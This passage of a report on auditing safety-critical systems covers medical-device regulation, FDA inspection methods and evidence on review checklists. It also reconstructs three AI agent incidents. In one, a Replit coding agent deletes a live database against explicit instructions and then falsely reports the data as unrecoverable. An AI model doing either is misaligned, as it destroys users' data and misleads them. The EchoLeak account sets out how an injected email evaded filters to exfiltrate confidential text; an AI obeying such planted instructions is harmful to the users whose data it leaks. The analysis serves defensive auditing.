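Finally, the code has to be traceable. Object-oriented programming made this harder, since a single line can call different functions depending on the data. Aviation responded first with extra review questions, like those in the 2004 handbook, and then in 2011 with a supplement to DO-178C. A language model is much harder to trace because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no line of code implements the rule about damaged goods. There are no decisions for coverage analysis to count, and a reviewer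 can't look for code that no requirement calls for.

The refund tool is different because it is ordinary code. An auditor could trace the requirement "the refund tool refuses an approval it has already used" from the shop's written policy to the lines that compare nonces, then to a test that submits the same approval twice, and then to a coverage result. For the instruction to refund only goods that arrived damaged, the auditor would have the written sentence and a set of trial results, but no code to read that connects the two.

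## How are medical devices and their makers audited?

Auditors check both the medical device and its manufacturer. For an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, they check whether the pump meets the legal requirements for such a device. They also check whether the manufacturer's procedures will keep producing safe pumps and whether the manufacturer acts when one fails. Audits of the manufacturer continue for as long as it sells devices, whereas the four aviation software reviews end with the final build.

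### A table of requirements for the product

In the EU, a manufacturer must show that its device meets the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation. Annex I has 23 numbered sections, on subjects from chemical properties to labels. The manufacturer has to list the requirements that apply and explain why the others don't. For each requirement that applies, the manufacturer must state how it showed conformity, which standards it used and exactly which document contains the evidence. Most manufacturers put all this in a table. Here is one row, set out vertically, for the software of an invented infusion pump.

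| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Section 17.2: develop the software according to the state of the art, taking into account the development life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation |
| Does it apply? | Yes. Software controls the flow rate and the alarms. |
| Standards used | IEC 62304 for the software life cycle; ISO 14971 for risk management |
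| Evidence | Development plan SP-04; risk management file RM-12; test report TR-88 for software version 4.2 |

The reviewer of a pump like this works for a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess devices. The table only shows the reviewer where to find the evidence. TR-88 might show that version 4.2 passed every test, while the pumps now on sale run version 4.3. The row would be complete even though its evidence was for an older version of the software.

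Rows marked "not applicable" need checking too. The manufacturer can exclude the section on radiation if the pump emits none, but it should not exclude the section on use by lay people if its brochure recommends the pump for patients at home.

Australia has a similar list, called the Essential Principles. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), refers manufacturers to an example checklist that indexes the evidence for each principle.

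The standards column has to supply the detail that Annex I leaves out, because "state of the art" is not a pass criterion. This evidence is expensive to produce. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for discontinuing products in the EU. Business associations, which have an interest in lighter rules, ran the survey.

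### How possible harm determines the software records

IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes by the harm it could contribute to, much as aviation does with its software levels. Under the 2006 standard as amended in 2015, software is Class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable. Other software is Class B if the worst possible harm is a non-serious injury, and Class C if the worst possible harm is death or serious injury. Software counts as Class C until someone classifies it.

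| Record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan and software requirements | ● | ● | ● |
| Architecture (the main parts and how they connect) | | ● | ● |
| Detailed design of each unit, the smallest separate part | | | ● |
| Verification of each unit | | ● | ● |
| Tests of the parts working together | | ● | ● |
| Tests of the whole software system | ● | ● | ● |
| Handling of reported problems | ● | ● | ● |

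When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so passing every test doesn't justify a lower class. Adding protection outside the software may lower it. For example, if the pump had a mechanical valve that kept the flow at a harmless rate whatever the software commanded, the flow-control software might no longer belong in Class C.

The manufacturer can also divide the program and give the parts different classes, if it can show that a failure in one part won't affect another. The page that displays usage statistics could then be Class A while flow control stays in Class C. An auditor should examine the separation, because if the two parts share memory, a fault in the statistics page could change the dose.

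To choose a class, the manufacturer needs to know what harm is possible, which it works out through risk management under ISO 14971. According to Gangopadhyay and colleagues' summary of the standard, manufacturers must identify hazards and hazardous situations, estimate and evaluate the risks, choose and verify measures to control them, and assess the remaining risk. They must also use what they learn after the device goes on sale.

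Suppose a nurse means to set the pump to 5.0 millilitres an hour but types 50. The patient receives an opioid ten times too fast and could stop breathing. As a control, the manufacturer has the pump reject any rate above a limit for the selected drug. That limit becomes a software requirement. IEC 62304 then requires the manufacturer to trace the hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, the specific cause, the control, and the test showing that the control works. Some risk remains because the nurse could select the wrong drug and get the wrong limit.

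Gangopadhyay and colleagues list other hazards that depend on people and surroundings, including misleading alarms, work under time pressure, and patients who are unusually sensitive to a drug.

Neither standard sets a limit on acceptable risk. In training slides for auditors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves that decision to each organisation. An auditor can check that the manufacturer set a limit and kept to it, but has less basis for objecting that the limit is too high. The refund agent's auditor has the same difficulty with the $100 threshold.

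### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets a manufacturer satisfy the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with a single audit of its quality management system. This system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control how it designs, makes and supports its products. The audit criteria combine ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management systems, with each country's own rules. The manufacturer hires the auditing organisation, as the vendor does under AIUC-1, but government regulators recognise the auditors and receive their reports.

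The FDA's *MDSAP Audit Approach* (2024) divides the work into seven processes with 90 tasks.

| Process | Tasks | Subject of one task |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 11 | Management's reviews of the quality system |
| Marketing authorisation and facility registration | 3 | Evidence that regulators have cleared the device |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | 16 | Investigations of products that fail requirements |
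| Adverse events and advisory notices | 2 | Notification of adverse events |
| Design and development | 17 | Validation of the design |
| Production and service controls | 29 | Validation of sterilisation |
| Purchasing | 12 | Selection of suppliers |

Each task cites the ISO clauses and national rules it covers. According to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026), a February 2026 revision removed the citations to an older US regulation but kept the tasks matched to ISO 13485.

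The auditor starts with management, then moves to measurement, design and production, and covers purchasing alongside the last three. The auditor can do the tasks within a process in any order, and can also change the order of the processes if they justify it in the report.

The sequence puts measurement before design so that auditors can use known problems to choose what to examine. At the pump manufacturer, the auditor might find 14 complaints that the alarm for a blocked line sounded late. The auditor therefore picks the alarm from the design projects. Its file shows that a new supplier now makes the pressure sensor, so the auditor asks how the company approved that supplier when reviewing purchasing, and checks whether anyone tests the sensors on arrival when reviewing production.

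The guide calls these connections "linkages". FDA training material explains that a failure in one process may be caused by a problem elsewhere. An auditor who examined each process separately might record a few late alarms, a missing supplier evaluation and a weak incoming test as three small problems. An auditor who traced the connections between them could find that they explain why a patient might not get a drug. The refund agent's coverage table has no such chain, but its auditor could add one by using last quarter's wrong refunds to choose which tools and instructions to examine.

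MDSAP prefers samples chosen this way, by judgment, though it also allows statistical ones. Following a trail is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how common they are. If the auditor opens the ten most worrying complaint files and finds that staff mishandled four, the auditor can't conclude that staff mishandled 40% of all complaints.

The programme runs in a three-year cycle. It begins with a complete audit, in which the auditor first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether the company follows them. A partial audit follows in each of the next two years, and a complete re-audit in the third. Every partial audit has to cover complaints, problem reports and recalls since the previous audit.

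### Grading a failure

Auditors often class a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, as "major" or "minor". The FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021) replaces the two labels with a grade from 1 to 5, so that regulators in different countries can exchange more precise results:

*grade = min(5, impact + repeat + no procedure + release)*

The impact is 3 if the ISO 13485 clause directly affects the device's safety or performance, as most clauses on design and production do. It is 1 for most clauses on management and documents, and for internal audits. The other three terms are each 0 or 1. The auditor adds one point if an earlier audit found a failure under the same sub-clause, another if the company had no documented procedure and also failed to do what was required, and a third if the failure put a defective device on the market.

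In one of the guide's examples, a manufacturer sells in Australia, Canada and the United States, but its procedure for reporting adverse events covers only Canada and the United States. After its device causes an adverse event in Canada, the manufacturer notifies the Canadian and US regulators but never considers notifying Australia's.

The auditor could write this up as a gap in a document (clause 4.2.5) or as a failure to report to regulators (clause 8.2.3). The guide uses 8.2.3 because safety is at stake. The example stops there, but the guide's rules are enough to finish grading it.

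| Term | Reasoning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Clause 8.2.3 directly affects safety | 3 |
| Repeat | Assume that earlier audits found no failure under this clause | 0 |
| No procedure | The procedure leaves Australia out entirely, and the company didn't consider reporting there | 1 |
| Release | Assume that the device met its specification | 0 |
| **Grade** | | **4** |

If the next audit found another reporting failure, the grade would be 5. Fixing the procedure the day after the audit wouldn't lower the original 4, because the grade records what the auditor found.

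The choice of clause affects the grade as much as two of the other terms combined. Under clause 4.2.5, the same failure would have started at 1. When several requirements fit, the guide therefore tells auditors to choose the one with the highest grade. A lapse that breaks only a company's own rule and raises no safety issue belongs under an indirect clause. For example, a company might skip its yearly recheck of an unchanged moulding process when ISO 13485 doesn't require the recheck.

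The system's main strength is that anyone with the same facts and the same clause should reach the same grade. But auditors normally combine several instances of one failure into a single nonconformity, so a company that missed 40 reports could get the same grade as one that missed a single report. The repeat rule can also count unrelated faults as repeats. In another of the guide's examples, one audit finds a badly validated coating process and the next finds a badly validated moulding process. The second counts as a repeat because both come under clause 7.5.6.

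Auditors record the grades on a form that deliberately has no total for the whole audit. A total would allow ten document errors to outweigh one unreported injury. Each regulator decides how to use the grades.

### How US inspections changed in 2026

The FDA also sends its own inspectors to manufacturers. For many years they used the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT), which the FDA set out in its *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999). NSF's *FDA Medical Device Inspections* (2026) describes QSIT as a "top-down" method that divided the quality system into seven subsystems and treated four of them as the foundation.

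The FDA stopped using QSIT on 2 February 2026, the day its new Quality Management System Regulation took effect. The regulation incorporates ISO 13485 into US law (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2026). The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the change in inspection method may matter more to manufacturers than the change in the rules.

The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) describes the new method, which covers six areas: change control, design, management oversight, measurement and improvement, purchasing, and production. An attachment divides these into 54 elements, such as "complaint handling". Four other sets of FDA requirements cover incident reports, corrections and removals, device tracking, and identification codes on devices.

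| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Routine inspection of a company with an acceptable record; follow-up after enforcement; response to a complaint or other warning | First inspection of a company; inspection before approval of a high-risk device |
| Minimum coverage of the six areas | One element from each, chosen by the inspector | 22 named elements, and one more for sterile products |

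Under Model 1, an inspector could therefore examine as few as six of the 54 elements. The inspector reads incident reports, recall records and complaints, then chooses elements according to the risks to patients. The inspector should add more if something looks wrong. For the pump with the late alarm, sensible choices would include complaint handling and design validation.

As with the FAA's shortened review instructions, this freedom makes results harder to compare, because two companies can each pass a Model 1 inspection without being checked on any of the same elements.

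Inspectors can now also read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old regulation. The FDA argues that this adds no burden, because manufacturers already show these records to other regulators. The records are valuable evidence of whether a company finds its own faults. But employees may write an internal audit less frankly if they expect an inspector to read it.

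Inspectors can cite a manufacturer for having poor design procedures or for not following its procedures, but they are still not allowed to cite it because they consider a design unsafe. They refer those doubts to the FDA's device reviewers. Even a thorough company audit therefore cannot replace the product evidence. Likewise, an auditor who found that the shop reviews every change to the refund agent's instructions would still not know whether the current instructions are good.

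After an inspection, the FDA classifies the result as no action, voluntary action, or official action. Official action can mean a warning letter or a court case. The list of observations that inspectors leave with a company includes a notice that the list isn't exhaustive and that the company must find and correct any other violations itself.

An MDSAP audit replaces the FDA's routine inspections, but the FDA can still inspect a participating manufacturer if it sees signs of a problem. An ISO 13485 certificate alone does not exempt a manufacturer from routine inspections.

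### Do inspections predict recalls?

If inspections measure quality, companies that do badly in them should later recall more devices. Ball, Siemsen and Shah tested this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), using data on FDA inspections of device plants. According to their online appendix, the data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2000 to 2006.

They used a Cox model, a statistical method, to estimate how different factors raised or lowered the rate of recalls over time. The model accounted for a plant's recent recalls, the number and risk class of its products, and the reason for the inspection, among other things.

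Inspection results did predict recalls, but they became unreliable as the same inspector kept returning to a plant. In one version of the model in the appendix, the recall rate after a clean inspection, relative to the rate after one that led to official action, is

*exp(−0.31 + 0.16k)*

where *k* is the number of further visits by the same inspector, counted from the model's baseline. At *k* = 0 the ratio is 0.73, so a clean result goes with a recall rate 27% lower. After one further visit the ratio is 0.86, and after two it is 1.01, which means that the best and worst results predict the same recall rate.

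The recall rate also rose with repeat visits by the same inspector, whatever the inspector concluded. Compared with the rate after an inspector's first visit to a plant, it was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third. The estimate for third visits is based on only 171 visits, compared with 1,285 for second visits.

In *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2017), Ball said the findings suggest a risk of complacency among inspectors. Siemsen's related explanation, in Today's Medical Developments, was that a plant's managers may relax their standards once they know the inspector.

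The appendix contains some evidence for and against these explanations. In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the inspector had also made the previous inspection, and the recall rate rose with each such visit. In the other 423, someone else had inspected the plant in between, and each such visit was associated with a recall rate about 40% lower. Knowledge of a plant therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself, and an inspection by someone else in between may help. But returning inspectors were about as likely as new ones to give the worst result, so there is no sign that they simply became lenient.

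The FDA didn't assign inspectors at random, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, the agency might send familiar inspectors back to plants it already considers risky. The researchers found that a plant's previous result didn't predict how experienced its next inspector would be. The pattern also held when they looked only at routine inspections, and when they compared different visits by the same inspector. These checks make the finding more credible, but they can't rule out a cause that the data don't record.

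Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, so a plant that reacts quickly to small faults could look worse than one that ignores them. Ball chose recalls over counts of violations because he considers recalls hard to manipulate, and because a falling violation count could mean either that the plant improved or that the inspector was less careful.

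A press release that DOTmed published as *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA* (2017) estimates that rotating inspectors could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. The estimate assumes that repeat visits by the same inspector cause the extra recalls, and the study didn't test rotation. The data also come from the QSIT period, so they don't show how predictive inspections under the 2026 programme are.

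For the refund agent, the study is indirect evidence that the shop should change its outside tester from time to time. With quarterly tests, the same tester would make a third visit within the first year. The shop could alternate between two firms, which would preserve some knowledge of the agent and let each firm check the other's work.

### What happens after approval

Approval depends on what the manufacturer knew before hospitals used the device. Once the device is in use, the FDA requires the manufacturer to report whenever it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

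Suppose a hospital complains that the pump's alarm for a blocked line sounded six minutes late. A nurse had already noticed the blockage, so the patient was unharmed. The manufacturer must still report the delay, because another patient could go without a vital drug for those six minutes. Its engineers find that software version 4.2 averages the pressure readings over too long a period and correct this in version 4.3.

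The correction affects most of the records described so far. The risk estimate in the risk management file was based on a delay of at most one minute, so the manufacturer has to estimate the risk again. The engineers need to retest the alarm and anything else the change could affect. The Annex I table needs a new test report in place of TR-88. Because the update reduces a risk to health, the manufacturer also has to report it to the FDA as a correction.

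The FDA gives higher priority to inspecting manufacturers whose devices have frequent recalls and incident reports, and inspectors read those reports before they arrive. If an earlier inspection led to observations, the next inspector checks the corrections, including whether the company found the cause, dealt with devices already in use, and confirmed that the correction worked. The FDA's examples of grounds for official action include failing to correct a significant fault from an earlier inspection and failing to use complaints in risk management.

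Recalls have led to changes in the requirements. The FDA's first manufacturing rules for devices, in 1978, didn't cover design before production. In 1990 Congress allowed the FDA to add design controls, after findings that faulty design accounted for a significant share of recalls. The controls took effect in 1997. An auditor could update the refund agent's checklist in the same way, by checking after each wrong refund whether an existing item covers that kind of error and adding one if not.

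Incident reports often describe a problem without identifying its cause. Gangopadhyay and colleagues discuss TruDi, a surgical navigation system. After it gained AI-supported functions, there were reports of incorrect positions and injured patients, but they didn't identify AI as the cause. A manufacturer needs detailed records from the device to determine whether AI was responsible, just as the shop needed the agent's memory log to explain the $480 refund.

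The system also depends on somebody noticing a failure and having a reason to report it. Nurses and patients usually do. A customer who receives a $96 refund by mistake has no reason to report it, but one whose valid claim the agent refuses will probably write again. If the shop relied on complaints, it would hear mostly about refunds the agent should have paid, and might loosen the policy while the wrong payments continued. The shop would have to look for wrong payments itself, for example by having an employee review a random sample of paid refunds each month.

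## Do safety checklists catch real faults?

Researchers have tested checklists mainly in two ways. Some counted how many known faults a checklist covered. Others planted faults in a document or program and compared how many of them reviewers found with and without a checklist. Checklists have done well on known faults but much less well in the experiments.

### Errors from two spacecraft

In the early 1990s Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied software errors that engineers had found late in the development of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, during integration and system testing. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, Lutz looked for the fault in the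 program, the human mistake that led to it, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were in functions that existed but didn't do what the requirements called for. In other cases the programmers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or had set a wrong limit. Wrong limits were especially likely to be safety-related (73%).

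Many of the causes were requirements that engineers had misunderstood or that nobody had identified. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from failing to recognise a requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them.

Engineers might expose such gaps before anyone writes code by applying a checklist to the requirements. Lutz took most of the questions for one such checklist from formal criteria that four other researchers had developed for software that controls physical processes, and translated them into plain English. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues published the resulting list as *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*. Its opening questions are whether the requirements specify what the software does when an input is out of range, what it does when an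 expected input never arrives, and how long it waits for that input.

The question about missing inputs would have led an engineer to the fallback rule behind the refund agent's unapproved $480 payment, because answering it means describing what happens when the approval service doesn't respond. But the shop's code does specify what to do in that case, so the answer is strictly "yes". The engineer would find the fault only by also asking whether the specified action is safe.

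Lutz then compared the checklist with the spacecraft errors, which had survived every earlier review. The checklist addressed the causes of 149 of the 192 safety-related errors (78%), according to the figure usually quoted.

The result is best read as an upper limit on how much the checklist would catch in practice. Lutz knew the errors while adapting the list and aimed it at their causes, an advantage the list wouldn't have on a new spacecraft. The advantage was only partial, because the underlying criteria came from earlier work on control theory and past accidents. A bigger problem is that "addressing the cause" of an error means only that some item on the list is relevant to that cause. An engineer who had the list in 1985, without knowing what was wrong, might have read that item and still missed the error. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a list that raised ten groundless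 questions for every real gap would have scored just as well.

### The same checklist on an unfinished system

Lutz, Helmer and colleagues (1998) gave the checklist a fairer trial in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*. They used it on cockpit displays whose requirements were still being written and whose software would need Level A certification. The team modeled the requirements, applied 28 of the 46 items to one display component and five to a more complicated one, and raised 34 issues.

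| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
| An update to the requirements or related documents resolved it | 11 |
| The developers still had to decide what the requirement should be | 9 |
| Other requirements or design details already answered it | 8 |
| The analyst had misunderstood something or made an error | 6 |

So at most 20 of the 34 were gaps in the requirements, and the other 14 took up somebody's time. One gap concerned an icon that disappears when an error flag is set. No requirement covered bringing the icon back when the flag clears.

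Nobody knew about these gaps in advance, so this is better evidence than the comparison with Voyager and Galileo. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, because building the models may have exposed some of the gaps by itself, and no second team did the same work without the checklist. We also don't know how many gaps the team missed. Besides using the checklist, Lutz and colleagues traced the effects of possible software failures forwards and the causes of hazards backwards. They identified nine hazardous failure modes, including a display that showed the autopilot as off while it was on.

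Some of the old items would apply to an AI agent almost unchanged. For example, "Obsolete data should not be used to generate outputs" is essentially the same as the item that requires the refund tool to reject an approval more than 30 minutes old.

*Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) reports that companies had also used the criteria on radar systems and a space station module, and that the criteria revealed important flaws but were hard to apply as a checklist. By then the list had grown from 26 criteria to nearly 60, possibly more. Leveson's remedy was to build as many of them as possible into the language engineers use to write requirements, so that an incomplete requirement would be either impossible to write or easy for software to flag.

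Leveson also describes experiments on problem solving in which people who received an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people who received none. They treated it as complete and didn't consider what it left out. Experts made the same mistake as novices. One of the researchers, who used diagrams of possible failures, called the effect "out of sight, out of mind". Those experiments didn't involve audits, but a checklist is also an incomplete representation of what can go wrong, so it may have the same effect.

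Some omissions are unavoidable because nobody can list a requirement before discovering it. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski found that many anomalies during testing and operations involved new requirements or new knowledge about existing ones.

### Three agent failures in hindsight

The comparison that Lutz made for spacecraft is also possible for AI agents. The verdicts below are this report's own reconstructions from public accounts, based on the refund agent's ten audit items, adapted to each system. They are inferences about what an auditor would have found, not audit results.

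In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed **EchoLeak**, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and files. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential documents, and the instructions make it put some of the confidential text into the web address of an image. The victim's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

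Copilot already had controls against this. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, which the researchers evaded by wording the email as advice to its human reader. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, so the researchers sent their request through an approved Microsoft service that passed it on.

**Replit.** In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product and described the episode publicly as it happened. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

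The 2026 case is Anthropic's own account of four incidents in which a configuration error left its models connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests. The models got into real outside systems, although they were running in tests and not in a product in use.

| Audit item | EchoLeak | Replit | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and versions | Probably pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
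| Permissions, judged from documents | Pass: Copilot could read only what its user could read | Fail: the agent could delete live data | Pass: the stated design had no internet access |
| Permissions, tried out | Pass | Fail: a trial deletion would have gone through | Fail: a trial connection would have gone through |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Pass: showing an answer wasn't an action that needed approval | Fail: the ban on changes was only an instruction to the model | Probably outside the scope, since the attacks were supposed to be simulated |
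| Untrusted text | Pass with familiar attacks, fail with Aim's | No bearing on the incident | No bearing on the incident |
| Incident response | Unclear | Probably fail: a drill would have exposed the false advice about restoring data | Unclear |

A routine audit would have caught the Replit fault without having to predict the model's behaviour. The agent had permission to delete live data, and no code stopped it from doing so without a person's approval. The blocking gate in OWASP's draft requirements addresses this weakness.

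Whether an audit would have caught the error in Anthropic's evaluations depends on how the auditor checked the test environment. Trying to open an outside website from inside it would have revealed the error in about a minute, but an auditor who only read the environment's description would have passed it.

The checklist would probably have missed EchoLeak, because none of its ten items covers what happens when a browser displays the agent's answer. Someone working through Copilot's workflow step by step might have added "Verify that nothing in an answer can make the browser send data outside the organisation." But Copilot would have passed that item too if the auditor had only read the list of approved addresses. Finding the fault required searching that list, as a patient attacker would, for a service that would relay the data.

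This evidence has the same weakness as Lutz's comparison, but to a greater degree. Every incident was public before anyone wrote the ten items, and one of OWASP's threat categories cites Replit. Three well-known failures are also a poor sample for estimating how often a similar audit would catch faults in agents that nobody has written about.

### What a checklist adds to an instruction

Controlled experiments avoid hindsight because the reviewers don't know what is wrong. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran one on code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before accepting them. They wrote 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website and planted two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

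The 150 participants, most of them professional developers, randomly received one of four sets of instructions. One group was asked only to review the code, and another was asked to look for security problems. The other two groups were also asked to look for security problems, but received a checklist as well. One checklist had 22 items adapted from OWASP's code review guide, and the other had seven items, all relevant to the code under review. Both included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

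| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 items | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven tailored items | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

Asking reviewers to look for security problems had a large effect. Reviewers who weren't asked found 8 of a possible 66 flaws (12%), while those who were asked but had no checklist found 44 of 82 (54%). The odds of finding a flaw, meaning flaws found divided by flaws missed, rose about eightfold, from 8/58 to 44/38. The abstract overstates this as an eightfold rise in probability, when the probability rose about four and a half times.

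Neither checklist added a statistically significant gain, but this doesn't show that the checklists had no effect. Braz and colleagues calculated that they needed 143 participants to measure the effect of the instruction, but only 117 took part in the comparison between checklists and no checklist. Based on their regression results, the tailored list multiplied the odds of finding MD5 by an estimated 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4, so it could have more than halved the odds or quadrupled them. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that a checklist has nearly as large an effect as telling people what kind of problem to look for.

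The participants' comments help to explain the result. Of the 76 who had a checklist, 32 called it helpful, and some went back to the error log only because of a checklist item. Others read the list after finishing their review, or ignored it. Participants who missed the MD5 flaw usually didn't know that MD5 is weak, and one who had looked at the algorithm judged it a good choice. The question "Does the code use MD5?" would have helped them, because a reviewer who thinks MD5 is strong can't find the flaw by checking whether the code uses strong cryptography. The drafter of an audit item can likewise supply the missing knowledge by naming the forbidden card, amount or setting instead of asking whether the controls are adequate.

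An earlier study that Braz and colleagues describe also suggests that attention is a large part of the problem. Researchers asked 40 computer science students to write code that stored passwords, but asked only half of them for a secure solution. Of those 20 students, 12 achieved at least some security. None of the other 20, who were told nothing about security, stored the passwords securely.

### Checklists against other ways of reading

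Older experiments compared checklists with "ad hoc" reading, in which reviewers use whatever method they like, and with more structured techniques. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) gave faulty requirements documents to 48 graduate students in teams of three. Some teams read ad hoc, and some used a checklist of general questions. In the rest, each member followed a "scenario", a set procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types. The checklist teams did no better than the ad hoc teams. The scenario teams found faults at a rate roughly 35% higher, and concentrating on one class didn't make their members worse at noticing others.

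Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) tested a related technique, perspective-based reading, on professionals in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-Experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-Based Reading of Code Documents*. Each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document and does part of that person's work. A reviewer in the role of a tester, for example, works out test cases. Sixty developers at Bosch Telecom took part in three rounds. Two-person teams found more defects with this technique than with a checklist, and spent less effort per defect. The study doesn't show whether the checklist was better than nothing, because no group reviewed the code without a set technique.

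*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) had the largest industrial sample, with 308 inspections by working engineers over three years. It found no significant improvement from checklists. The inspector mattered far more, since faults found per hour varied tenfold between individuals. One engineer found 53% of the faults on average, and two together found 76%, close to the 78% expected if two such engineers missed faults independently of each other.

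The smallest of these studies is Akinola and Osofisan's *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (2009). Twenty final-year students searched 156 lines of Java for 18 planted errors. Ten students used a checklist and ten did not. Akinola and Osofisan report no significant difference (*p* = 0.27, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant) and conclude that the two techniques are about equally good.

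Their own data point to a different conclusion. They sorted each group into teams of one, two, three and four students, averaged the scores in each team, and compared one group's four averages with the other's. One student therefore counted as much as a team of four. The 20 individual scores, which they also publish, give a clearer result. Ad hoc readers, who had no checklist, found 46% of the errors on average, and checklist readers found 33% (*p* of about 0.005 on a standard test).

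This doesn't show that the checklist made the students worse at spotting errors. The ad hoc readers spent 59 minutes on average and the checklist readers 42, and both groups found between eight and nine errors an hour. Perhaps the students with a list stopped when they reached the end of it. With ten students in each group, the more patient ones may also have ended up in the ad hoc group by chance.

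### Why the results differ

If Braz and colleagues had compared their checklist groups only with reviewers who had no special instructions, checklists would have seemed very effective. But the results from the group that received the request without a list show that the request alone could account for the improvement. Any study that gives one group a security checklist and the other group nothing has this problem, because reviewers also learn from the list what the review is about.

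The difference between students and professionals doesn't fully explain the mixed results. Hatton's engineers and most of the participants in the code review experiment were professionals, and they gained no more from a checklist than the graduate students in the 1995 study. Results also vary among students. Braz and colleagues cite a study of undergraduates in which checklist readers found more issues than ad hoc readers and reported half as many false ones.

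Tailoring the checklist items to the code made no clear difference in the 2022 experiment, although specific questions ought to work better than general ones. Akinola and Osofisan give an example of a uselessly general question, "Is the inspected artifact correct?", which a reviewer can answer only by doing the whole review. It may matter more whether the reviewer has a task to do. The scenarios and perspectives that beat checklists in other studies set tasks such as deriving a test case from a requirement, which is hard to do without understanding the requirement, whereas a reviewer can tick "yes" on a checklist after a glance.

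Even that advantage isn't reliable. Akinola and Osofisan mention a 2002 comparison on software design diagrams in which readers using checklists found 70% of the defects and those using perspective-based reading found 69%.

The most favourable figure for security checklists comes from a field study cited by Braz and colleagues. Outside hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability in software whose developers hadn't followed OWASP's checklist. Developers who did follow it used it to write software rather than to review it. The checklist also wasn't assigned at random, so the teams that used it may have been more careful in other ways too.

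### Surgical teams

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery, where the results also conflict. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the introduction of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff used it to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before its introduction to 0.8% among 3,955 afterwards, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

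Ontario's government later required hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists, and nearly all of them adopted one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a drop that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving like the one in 2009.

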